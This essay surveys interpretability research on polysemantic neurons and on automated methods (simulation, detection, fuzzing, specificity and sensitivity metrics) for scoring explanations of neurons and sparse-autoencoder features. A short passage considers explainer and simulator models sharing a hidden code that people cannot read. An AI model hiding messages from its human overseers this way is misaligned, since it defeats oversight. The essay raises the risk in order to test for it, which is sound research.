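The most famous polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image model that Google released in 2014. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the 2020 paper as saying that the neuron responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes or pointed objects. Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK reports that V-shaped flames activate it and rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

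This neuron passes the list rule, since the 2020 paper could already list what it responded to. Under the narrow rule, the result depends on the choice of concepts. The neuron's ratio $r_i$ is 0.5 if the features are "cat face" and "car front" and it responds equally to both, but 1 if the only relevant feature is "V shape". The neuron also passes the offshoot rule if V shapes are its central concept, although cat legs fit awkwardly because they form a V only in some poses.

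Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, published by the news aggregator Head Topics, the new version says that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that they share a V shape. This doesn't establish that the neuron detects V shapes in general, because a neuron that was active on V-shaped cats and cars but only weakly active on other V shapes would also fit the description.

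The main example from language is a neuron that at first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization, in which a neuron builds on what it already responds to as training continues, adding related concepts. Superposition, by contrast, would combine unrelated concepts in one neuron.

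The "iy" neuron fails the narrow rule because no single narrow concept covers both the letters and the phrase. It passes the offshoot rule only if a chain of relationships is enough, because "iy" and "do it yourself" are connected only through "diy", which is related to "iy" by spelling and to "do it yourself" by meaning.

Accepting chains is a problem because a chain can connect almost anything. Lipstick can be linked to pigs through the expression "lipstick on a pig", and pigs are similar to wild boars. ResNet-50 can't have grouped lipstick with wild boars this way, because it learned from images rather than idioms. Recursive generalization is more specific because it involves an order of events. If it is right, saved copies of the language model from different stages of training should show the neuron responding to "iy" before it responds to "do it yourself".

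Cammarata gives a better example, a neuron from a frontier language model that was mostly active on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns text into unreadable strings of letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses he found "pr" words, and the Bengali, once translated, also involved "pr". The inputs look unrelated until someone decodes or translates them, so the neuron may pass even the narrow rule. Anyone can check the explanation by decoding other Base64 strings and seeing whether the neuron ignores those without "pr".

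| Neuron | Narrow rule | Offshoot rule | List rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| V shapes, cats and cars | Depends on whether "V shape" is the concept | Probably passes | Passes |
| "iy", "diy", "do it yourself" | Fails | Passes if a chain is enough | Passes |
| "pr" in several encodings | Passes if the explanation holds up | Passes | Passes |
| Lipstick and wild boars | Fails | Fails unless someone finds a real link | Passes |

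### Nanda's objection and how to test it

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history, while a post quoted by thezvi says interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, found it merely fine.

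Cammarata accepts that some neurons have two or three groups of inputs, but argues that the groups belong together because the network treats them as similar. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he goes further and says that "monosemanticity is almost the wrong question". He would rather ask what a neuron lets through to the rest of the network and what it keeps out.

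This argument concerns the neuron's role in the model rather than its inputs. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* similarly requires a monosemantic unit to correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation. It also requires that splitting the unit further would not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. Under this definition, a coherent set of inputs is evidence of monosemanticity but doesn't prove it. The condition on splitting challenges Cammarata's argument, because *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to divide some polysemantic neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 into more monosemantic parts. That result doesn't settle the case of 4e:55, which is in a later layer.

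The two sides could make progress without agreeing on a definition by checking whether the broad description predicts activations that nobody used to write it. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) has a general formula for this. For an explanation $e$ and new items $z$, the improvement over an uninformed guess is

$$P(e)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[s(p_e(z),y(z))\big]-\mathbb{E}_z\big[s(p_0(z),y(z))\big],$$

where $y(z)$ is what the unit actually does, $p_e(z)$ is the prediction from the explanation, $p_0(z)$ is the uninformed guess, and $s$ gives higher scores to better predictions.

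Doing better than guessing is not enough to confirm "V shapes", because "cat faces and car fronts" would also do better than guessing. On a set of 50 ordinary cat faces and 50 landscapes without V shapes, both descriptions could be right every time, while guessing would be right half the time. The test has to include images for which the two descriptions predict different responses.

| New image | Prediction from "cat faces and car fronts" | Prediction from "V shapes" |
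|---|---|---|
| Pointed cat face | Active | Active |
| Rounded car front | Active | Inactive |
| Corner of a pool table | Inactive | Active |
| Snail's shell | Inactive | Inactive |

The pool table favors Cammarata's reading. The snail's shell and the dobermann are less helpful because neither is a cat or a car, so the old description also predicts that the neuron will be inactive. Rounded car fronts and a random selection of V shapes would be much more informative than more hand-picked examples.

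Random selection matters because a broad label can fit everything that activates a neuron and still be wrong. Hyperdimensional describes a hypothetical neuron that activates on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and suggests that all of these are made in Italy. If the neuron does not activate on other things Italy makes, such as shoes, pasta and furniture, "made in Italy" is a bad explanation. The check for this is sensitivity, the share of inputs containing the stated concept that activate the unit.

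Weak activations need testing as well. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* has a judge rank new examples with low, medium and high activations by strength, using only the explanation. Even a good result would leave Nanda's other worry, that correct descriptions of individual neurons can miss what the neurons do together. Hindustan Times illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects that, combined with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world.

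## Automated scoring by explanation, simulation and classification

Testing an explanation on new text is manageable for one neuron, but GPT-2 XL has 307,200. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to do this testing. Their method produced the 1.7% figure for GPT-2 XL. Researchers still use it in 2026, alongside tests that need less compute because they use yes-or-no questions instead of numerical predictions.

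### Explainer, simulator and correlation

The procedure uses three models. The subject model is the one under study, here GPT-2 XL. The explainer writes an explanation of a neuron based on its strongest activations, and the simulator predicts the neuron's activations from that explanation. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator.

According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, the explainer receives the five 64-token excerpts with the neuron's highest activations. Each token appears next to its activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. The simulator then receives the explanation and excerpts without activations, and must predict each token's activation as a number from 0 to 10.

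A language model gives a probability to every possible answer, and the method uses all of these probabilities rather than only the likeliest number. If $p_t(k)$ is the simulator's probability for the number $k$ at token $t$, the simulated activation is

$$s_t=\sum_{k=0}^{10}k\,p_t(k).$$

A simulator that is torn equally between 7 and 9 therefore predicts 8. The simulation score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations $a_t$:

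$$r=\frac{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t(s_t-\bar s)^2}}.$$

In this hypothetical example, a neuron is active on verbs in instructions, and each word of the excerpt is one token. The table gives the neuron's real activations and the predictions from two explanations.

| | Preheat | the | oven | and | grease | a | cake | tin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
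| Real activation | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "verbs in instructions" | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "cooking" | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

For "verbs in instructions", the top of the fraction is 88 and the two sums under the root are 86 and 96, so the score is $88/\sqrt{86\times96}\approx0.97$. For "cooking", it is $36/\sqrt{86\times56}\approx0.52$. The second explanation is wrong, but it still scores fairly well because the verbs in a recipe are often cooking words.

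Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so predictions of 4 and 4 for the two verbs would have scored exactly as well as 8 and 8. This is reasonable, since a short phrase can hardly convey how strong an activation will be, but it means that predictions can get a perfect score even if their values are wrong.

### Top-and-random sampling

In practice the score pools the tokens from several excerpts, and the choice of excerpts can change it a lot. Suppose the test also includes eight tokens from a football report, where the neuron is inactive and both explanations correctly predict zeros. The score of "cooking" then rises from 0.52 to 0.62. If the eight extra tokens instead come from a software guide, and the neuron has an activation of 8 on two verbs, "cooking" predicts neither activation and its score falls to 0.28.

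Bills and colleagues used two kinds of sample. Random-only scoring uses five random excerpts, the natural choice for measuring how well an explanation fits a neuron's behavior in ordinary text. But five excerpts contain only 320 tokens, so a neuron that fires on 0.1% of tokens has about a 73% chance of being inactive on all of them, even if its activations are spread evenly through the text. The correlation is undefined when that happens.

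Top-and-random sampling combines five excerpts that have very high activations with five random ones, so that there are always strong activations to predict. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses the same sampling for the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), usually called features. The paper explains that 640 tokens of random text would probably contain no strong activations for any but the most common features.

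The drawback of top-and-random scoring is a bias towards the strongest activations, since weaker ones can enter the test only through the random half. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) give another reason for reporting both scores. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation that covers all its activity, and the top-and-random score gives some idea of how well the method would work if polysemanticity were not a problem.

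### What GPT-4 made of GPT-2 XL

Most of the explanations scored badly. The average score was about 0.15, and OpenAI reported just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.33% of the total, with a score of at least 0.8. OpenAI interprets a score this high as a sign that the explanation covers most of what the neuron does when it is strongly active, as judged by GPT-4. This is a weaker claim than covering most of its behavior. OpenAI also found most of the well-explained neurons not very interesting.

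Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply as the subject model grew. OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain. The drop with model size could mean that larger models have more polysemantic neurons, or that their neurons have single meanings that GPT-4 failed to put into words.

As a baseline, Bills and colleagues used a table of each neuron's average activation on every token in the vocabulary. The table works well for neurons that respond to particular words regardless of context, so it helps identify neurons that respond to more than individual words. One member of the team used it to find neurons that respond to similes. Another noticed that the explanations tended to be too broad.

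Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation using the neuron's activations on them. More capable explainers also improved scores, although GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those written by people. Certain changes to the subject model's activation function improved scores too.

The largest improvement came from giving up on single neurons. If $h_t$ lists the activations of all the neurons in a layer at token $t$, any direction $v$ has an activation of its own, $v\cdot h_t$. Atkinson and Feucht describe how the search for better directions worked:

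1. Start with a random direction, have GPT-4 explain it, and simulate its activations from the explanation.
2. Keep the simulated activations fixed and adjust $v$ so that its real activations correlate better with them.
3. Explain the adjusted direction and repeat.

In layer 10, the directions found this way had a mean top-and-random score of 0.718, higher than the scores of roughly 98.5% of individual neurons. The mean for the layer's neurons was 0.147. This suggests that much of what the layer represents has a short explanation but doesn't line up with single neurons, as the theory of superposition would predict. But the search optimizes the score directly, so the 0.718 mean is for directions selected for being easy to explain. It also doesn't show how many different concepts those directions cover.

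OpenAI's team mistakenly ran the GPT-2 models with a slightly different activation function from the original, according to an August 2023 notice from its code repository, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the median error in a neuron's activation was 0.009, and one activation in a thousand was off by more than 0.17. Errors of this size seem unlikely to matter much for the strongest activations.

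### Could the two models share a private code?

GPT-4 both writes the explanation and interprets it, so an explanation could in principle contain odd wording that means nothing to a person but leads another copy of GPT-4 to the right predictions. Atkinson and Feucht call this steganography, the practice of hiding a message in ordinary-looking text. To test for it, Bills and colleagues had people judge the explanations, and people tended to prefer those with higher scores. This is decent evidence against steganography, since coded explanations would score well but look bad to people. It doesn't show that people could themselves predict the activations, which is much harder than choosing the better of two explanations.

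If GPT-4 wrongly explains a neuron as responding to legal terms, the explanation will score low even if a second copy of GPT-4 would judge it convincing, because the second copy's predictions won't match the real activations. The score can still mislead when both copies interpret a phrase in the same unusual way. Suppose the neuron is active only on the names of courts, the explainer writes "legal terms", and the simulator predicts activations mainly on the names of courts. The explanation gets a high score, but a person who took it literally would also expect activations on "plaintiff" and "contract".

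The opposite error, where a correct explanation gets a low score because the simulator can't apply it, is probably more common. Simulators in the 2023 study improved with size but did not reach human performance.

### Detection and fuzzing

For a unit that is rarely active, predicting the activations is mostly a matter of predicting where they are not zero. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, use this as an argument for replacing simulation with classification. If a unit is active on a share $f$ of tokens, and its activations there have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then knowing only where it is active captures this share of the variance:

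$$\frac{(1-f)\mu^2}{\sigma^2+(1-f)\mu^2}.$$

When $\sigma$ is half of $\mu$, this is 80% for a unit that is very rarely active and 67% for one active on half of all tokens. The argument is therefore stronger for SAE features, which Paulo and colleagues designed their tests for, than for dense neurons.

In their detection test, a language model called the scorer gets an explanation and five short texts, and returns a 1 for each text it predicts will activate the feature and a 0 for the rest. Fuzzing works the same way, except that some tokens in each text are marked with double angle brackets, and the scorer checks whether every marked token fits the explanation. For an explanation about positions in American football, a text with "tight end" marked is correct, but one with "about" and "men" marked is not, even if the text is about football coaches.

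Both prompts describe the scorer as a meticulous linguistics researcher and include solved examples. The detection prompt that Paulo and colleagues print includes an instruction about mislabeled tokens that belongs to fuzzing, since detection has no marked tokens. One of its solved examples labels a text about a tackle and a guard as a match for football positions but not one about a defensive end, which is also a football position. It is unclear how much these flaws affected the scores.

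Simulation comes in two versions with very different costs. In the token-by-token version, the simulator writes its predictions one at a time. In the all-at-once version, the prompt contains the whole excerpt with every activation marked as unknown, and the researcher reads the simulator's probabilities at each of those positions from a single pass. Paulo and colleagues estimated what each method would cost with 100 texts per feature.

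| Method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features with Llama 70B | Cost per 100,000 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

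The price of all-at-once simulation with Claude is theoretical, because providers of the leading closed models did not give access to the probabilities it requires. At the Llama prices, scoring as many units as GPT-2 XL has neurons would cost about $1,800 with detection and $57,000 with token-by-token simulation.

Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation, but their scores only partly agree with simulation scores. Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation with the simulation score was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Paulo and colleagues expected fuzzing to correlate more strongly because, like simulation, it tests individual tokens, whereas detection tests only the text as a whole.

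Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 explanations. The raters looked at 700 texts and chose one of four options for each, from "Explanation not related to the text" to "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens". The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With so few explanations, fuzzing's lead could easily be chance, and its task is also the most similar to the raters' task. Still, classification did about as well as simulation at a fraction of the price. The correlation was only 0.32 for a score based on text embeddings and 0.34 for one based on how much an explanation helps a model predict the text. The embedding score costs only about $50 per 100,000 features, so Paulo and colleagues suggest it for a first rough sorting.

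Disagreements between an explanation's scores can show what is wrong with it. One feature's explanation was "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", with a remark about formal tone. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because a marked "is" fits the explanation, but 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because verbs like this occur in most English texts. Another explanation, which described web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. A marked web address is easy to recognize, but the simulator had to predict which parts of the address would activate the feature, and the explanation didn't specify them.

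### Choosing the non-activating examples

A classification test also needs texts that do not activate the unit, and the choice of these texts largely determines how hard the test is. EleutherAI, the research group that did much of this work, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad. It gives the feature perfect specificity (the share of its activations on which the stated concept is present), because every activation is on that word. But the feature's sensitivity (the share of texts containing the concept that activate it) is low, because it does not activate on most other uses of "stop". EleutherAI treats the explanation as a predictor of activation, so it calls specificity "recall" and sensitivity "precision".

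Random text will rarely reveal this. Suppose "stop" appears in one text in a hundred. A test with 100 activating texts and 100 random non-activating texts would contain about one counterexample, and the broad explanation would score about 99.5%. If the 100 non-activating texts all contained "stop" in other contexts, the same explanation would score 50%, the same as guessing. Simulation has the same weakness because its random excerpts would also rarely contain the word.

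A narrow explanation has the opposite fault. If the explanation is "stop after don't", the feature's sensitivity (EleutherAI's precision) is perfect, because the feature is active wherever that phrase occurs. Its specificity (EleutherAI's recall) is lower, because the feature is also sometimes active after "won't", which the explanation leaves out. The test can detect this error without special non-activating texts if the activating texts include enough cases of "won't".

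Researchers can find harder non-activating texts by taking them from similar features, meaning those whose directions in the model's vector space are close to that of the feature under test. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of explanations couldn't distinguish between such neighbors. EleutherAI points out that neighboring features are sometimes active on the same text, so a text taken from a neighbor may also activate the feature under test.

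Versions of fuzzing differ in where they put the wrong marks. EleutherAI's first version, from July 2024, used texts that activate the feature and marked random inactive tokens in some of them. The scorer, Llama 3 70B, was very bad at recognizing the wrongly marked texts, and EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard. In 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features and their explanations, described an easier version that marks random tokens in texts that do not activate the feature.

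The two versions test different things. If the imaginary neuron for verbs in instructions is wrongly explained as "cooking", a scorer who believes the explanation will accept wrong marks on "oven" and "cake" in a recipe and lose points. The same scorer will reject wrong marks on random words in a football report, which makes "cooking" look much better than it should. The high fuzzing score for web addresses probably has the same cause, since Paulo and colleagues say most of the wrong marks were on text that wasn't a web address.

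The proportion of non-activating texts also affects a scorer's accuracy. EleutherAI's first detection test had 50 activating texts and 20 non-activating ones, so a scorer that always answered "yes" would have been right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore reported balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on each group, which gives such a scorer 50%. Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts of each kind. In their test, explanations assigned to the wrong features had a median score of 0.51, and real explanations had medians of around 0.75.

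The activating texts also need to be chosen carefully. Paulo and colleagues divide a feature's activations into ten bands by strength and take ten texts from each, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. This penalizes explanations based only on the strongest activations. For one feature, an explainer given only the most strongly activating texts described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When given texts from the whole range, it added colloquial words such as "buff" and the name Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. But for another feature, the top texts led to an explanation about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while the whole range led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

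### Fine-tuned explainers and simulators

Simulation has become much cheaper since 2023, mainly because researchers now train small models to do it. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research organization Transluce explained all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $0.046 each. They explained each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The two are sometimes related. For example, one neuron activates positively on mentions of the east and negatively on places on the US west coast.

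Their explainer generates 25 candidate explanations for each side of a neuron, and they keep the one with the highest simulation score. They show five candidates for one neuron. The best, a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86, while "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01.

GPT-4 would have been too expensive as a simulator for so many candidate explanations, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict activations directly from an explanation and a text. They trained a first simulator on randomly chosen explanations, many of them bad, and used it to rank the candidates for a new set of neurons. They then trained the final simulator on the best-ranked ones. They also fine-tuned the explainer, GPT-4o-mini, on explanations that had scored well.

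To compare the results with human work, one author wrote explanations for 100 neurons, with access to the simulator and about three attempts per neuron. These averaged 0.55, and the automatic explanations averaged 0.61. The comparison somewhat favors the automatic method, which had 25 attempts. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that a fine-tuned simulator may learn links between explanations and activations that make no sense to people. This is a stronger form of the old worry about a private code, because training now rewards whatever improves the predictions.

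They therefore scored the same explanations with an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, prompted in the 2023 style. The automatic explanations still scored higher, but the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. This supports the ranking, but the absolute values mean little, since replacing the simulator alone changed the average for the same 100 neurons from 0.61 to 0.38.

The scores are even less comparable with GPT-2 XL's average of 0.15. Both are top-and-random scores, but Choi and colleagues tested on 20 top excerpts and five random ones, which weights strong activations much more heavily than the original five and five. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) also used top-and-random scoring, with four excerpts of each kind and GPT-4o as both explainer and simulator.

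*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains an explainer that doesn't need excerpts to explain a feature. It first uses a simulator, trained as Choi and colleagues describe, to find the best explanation for each of many features. The explainer then learns to produce these explanations from the feature's direction alone, which it receives in place of a word in its input. Any quirk of the simulator affects which explanations the explainer learns from, so the same simulator would be a poor choice for scoring the explainer's output.

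### Current benchmarks

The original simulation score remains in use. *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses several AI agents to explain polysemantic neurons, measures success by the correlation between simulated and real activations on held-out text. But "simulation" now covers procedures that differ in important ways. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which attributes most of the variation in automatic scores to choices in the pipeline, prompts Gemini Flash to estimate how strongly a feature would activate on each of several "pieces of text". Unless these pieces are single tokens, this is closer to graded detection than to the 2023 method.

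Detection has become the usual choice for comparing SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used it as one of eight measures for more than 200 SAEs. As *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains, the judge writes an explanation from 15 windows of 21 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. It then lists which of 14 new, unmarked windows it predicts will activate the feature. Two of these windows contain the feature's strongest activations, two are drawn from its remaining activations, with stronger ones more likely to be chosen, and ten are random. The score is the share of the 14 windows that the judge classifies correctly.

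The test is unbalanced. For a rarely active feature, the ten random windows will almost always be inactive, so a judge that lists nothing gets 10 out of 14, or 71%. A judge that finds only two of the four active windows and makes no other mistake gets 86%. The useful part of the scale is therefore much narrower than it appears. This may be one reason why automated scores, as Karvonen and colleagues remark, often distinguish poorly between SAE designs.

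Even on a well-balanced test, a scorer can do well without using the explanation if the test texts themselves reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) studies such shortcuts with a scorer of 22.7 million parameters, several hundred times smaller than the simulator of Choi and colleagues. The scorer learned from 360 features to predict which tokens in a text are active, given the explanation, and then predicted the activations of 100 features it had not seen. Such a scorer could pick up regularities unrelated to the explanation. For example, if every activating excerpt has its strongest token in the middle, predicting a high activation there will produce a positive correlation whatever the explanation is. Running the same scorer with the explanations removed, or swapped between features, would show how much of its score depends on them.

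## Specificity and sensitivity

Most mistakes in explanations make them either too broad or too narrow. For the feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word stop" was too broad and "stop after don't" was too narrow. Some popular scores can detect only one of these two kinds of mistake, but specificity and sensitivity measure them separately.

### Two conditional probabilities

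Let $A$ mean that a unit is active on a token, and $C$ that the stated concept is present there. Then

$$\text{specificity}=P(C\mid A),\qquad \text{sensitivity}=P(A\mid C).$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so specificity counts only the tokens where the unit is active, and sensitivity only those where the concept is present. The invented neuron with the explanation "the verb that opens a numbered instruction" was active on 1,000 of a million tokens, and 950 of those 1,000 were such verbs. Suppose the million tokens contain 1,900 of these verbs.

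| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Neuron inactive | 950 | 998,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,900 | 998,100 | 1,000,000 |

The specificity is 950/1,000, or 95%, and the sensitivity is 950/1,900, or 50%. The explanation covers nearly everything that activates the neuron, but activation predictions based on it would be wrong for half of the verbs.

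Low specificity is the usual sign of a polysemantic unit. A neuron that responds equally often to lipstick and wild boars has a specificity of about 50% for either one. Low sensitivity is compatible with a single meaning, because the true concept may be narrower than the stated one. This is a reason to check specificity first when testing for monosemanticity. But high specificity alone is easy to achieve, since the explanation "any text" has a specificity of 100% for every unit.

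Researchers who study sparse autoencoders usually use the two words in this sense. Others use "precision" and "recall", which swap meanings depending on whether one treats the explanation as a prediction of the unit's activity or the unit as a classifier for the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the explanation as the prediction, but they call the choice arbitrary and note that it has led to conflicting definitions in the literature.

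| Quantity | Name here | If the explanation is the predictor | If the unit is the classifier | In medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P(C\mid A)$ | Specificity | Recall | Precision | Positive predictive value |
| $P(A\mid C)$ | Sensitivity | Precision | Recall | Sensitivity |

In medicine, "specificity" means the share of healthy people who test negative. The equivalent for a unit is the share of concept-free tokens on which it is inactive. For the invented neuron, this is 998,050/998,100, or 99.995%. The wrong explanation, "cooking recipes", would score almost as high. If recipes make up 20,000 of the million tokens, the neuron is inactive on 979,400 of the other 980,000, or 99.94%, even though only 40% of its activations are in recipes. This measure hardly distinguishes a good explanation from a bad one when a unit is rarely active, because the unit is inactive on nearly all tokens.

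### The pet neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the two errors with six pictures, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron is active on the first three, so the right explanation is "pet". Besides specificity and sensitivity, they compute intersection-over-union (IoU), which divides the number of pictures where the neuron is active and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these is true:

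$$\text{IoU}=\frac{P(A\text{ and }C)}{P(A\text{ or }C)}.$$

| Explanation | Specificity | Sensitivity | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" have the same specificity, while "pet", "dog" and "cat" have the same sensitivity. Only IoU gives "pet" alone the highest score. A person who checks an explanation against a neuron's strongest activations measures only specificity, so they would accept "animal".

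The F1 score, the harmonic mean of specificity and sensitivity, always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU, because $\text{F1}=2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$. However, the order of the wrong explanations depends on the pictures. "Dog" scores higher than "animal" here, but without the monkey and the flamingo, "animal" would have an IoU of 0.75 and score higher than "dog".

### Deleting and doubling the labels

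The same idea can test any metric. Oikarinen and colleagues reduce each scoring method to two lists with one entry per input. One list contains the unit's activations, and the other contains labels for whether the concept is present. A metric is a formula that turns the two lists into a score. Methods that look very different, such as asking people about the strongest activations and simulating activations with GPT-4, then differ in only four ways: the formula, the source of the labels, whether the labels apply to tokens or whole inputs, and the choice of inputs.

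This made it possible to compare 18 metrics with everything else held fixed. Oikarinen and colleagues started with a correct explanation for each neuron and damaged its labels in two ways:

- In the missing labels test, they deleted each positive label with a probability of one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow.
- In the extra labels test, they added positive labels to random inputs until there were about twice as many, which imitates an explanation that is too broad.

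A sound metric should give the damaged labels a lower score. To pass, a metric's score had to drop by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. The tests covered real units from image and language models and simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The table gives results for the real units.

| Metric | Score fell after deleting half the labels | Score fell after doubling the labels | Passed both tests |
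|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Specificity alone | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Sensitivity alone | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Top-and-random correlation | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |

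Cosine similarity is correlation computed without first subtracting each list's mean. AUC and AUPRC are useful when the labels are graded, such as a model's estimate of how likely the concept is to be present. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen activating input has a higher label than a randomly chosen inactive one. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes specificity and sensitivity over every cutoff for counting the concept as present.

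Of the 18 metrics, only the five in the upper part of the table passed. Adding labels can't lower specificity, because extra labels can only cover more of the neuron's activations. Deleting labels at random removes the same proportion of correct and incorrect labels, so sensitivity stays the same on average and falls for about half of the neurons by chance.

Most of the other failures occur because the concepts are rare. Suppose a neuron is active on 0.1% of inputs and its explanation is perfect. Doubling the number of inputs labeled with the concept reduces accuracy only from 100% to 99.9%, because the explanation is still right about nearly all the inputs where the neuron is inactive. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 and correlation from 1 to about 0.71, and these drops are almost the same for any rare concept. Balanced accuracy, which EleutherAI used for its detection test, averages specificity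 with the share of inactive inputs that lack the concept. Extra labels don't affect specificity and barely change the other term, which explains why so many neurons failed the test.

Top-and-random sampling also makes correlation fail. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of a neuron's activations and 25 random ones. The score can fall only if the random half includes an input with a false label. The chance of this is $1-0.99^{25}$, or 22%, if such inputs make up 1% of all inputs, and 2.5% if they make up 0.1%. In the simulations, the score fell in 22.6% and 2.7% of cases, so the size of the random sample seems to explain nearly all of the failure.

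The errors in real explanations may not be random. Someone who mistakes a pet neuron for an animal neuron adds bears and monkeys, not random pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on an image classifier with real categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They replaced each concept with the next broader category or with its largest subcategory. The same five metrics passed, while specificity, accuracy, AUC and top-and-random correlation still failed.

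A metric can pass both tests and still be flawed. Cosine similarity passed, but adding 1 to every activation of a set of neurons left it unable to match them with their concepts, even though the next layer could cancel such a shift. The other metrics didn't change.

### Neurons with a known function

Oikarinen and colleagues also checked whether each metric could pick out the right explanation from a list. This test requires neurons whose function is already known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one category. They scored every pairing of a neuron with an explanation, then measured how well the scores separated the correct pairs from the incorrect ones. The result is 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect pair, and close to 0 for random guessing.

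Correlation had the highest average, 0.8765, followed by cosine similarity at 0.8666 and AUPRC at 0.8406. Top-and-random correlation averaged only 0.6606, slightly below specificity alone at 0.6722, so the choice of inputs moved correlation from first place to near the bottom.

The two kinds of test don't agree completely. Sensitivity alone scored 0.8039, almost as high as F1 and IoU at 0.8140, despite failing the missing labels test. This is likely because most wrong explanations in such a list are about something else, which makes them easier to reject than one that is slightly too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that last-layer neurons may differ systematically from the hidden neurons that researchers want to explain. The first two tests are probably the better evidence, because many of the failures follow from the formulas without any assumptions about the network.

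### GPT-4's most confident explanations

The explanations that Bills and colleagues produced for GPT-2 XL had top-and-random scores, so their quality on other text was an open question. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the best of them. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, about 0.6% of the total. (OpenAI's own count was just over 1,000.)

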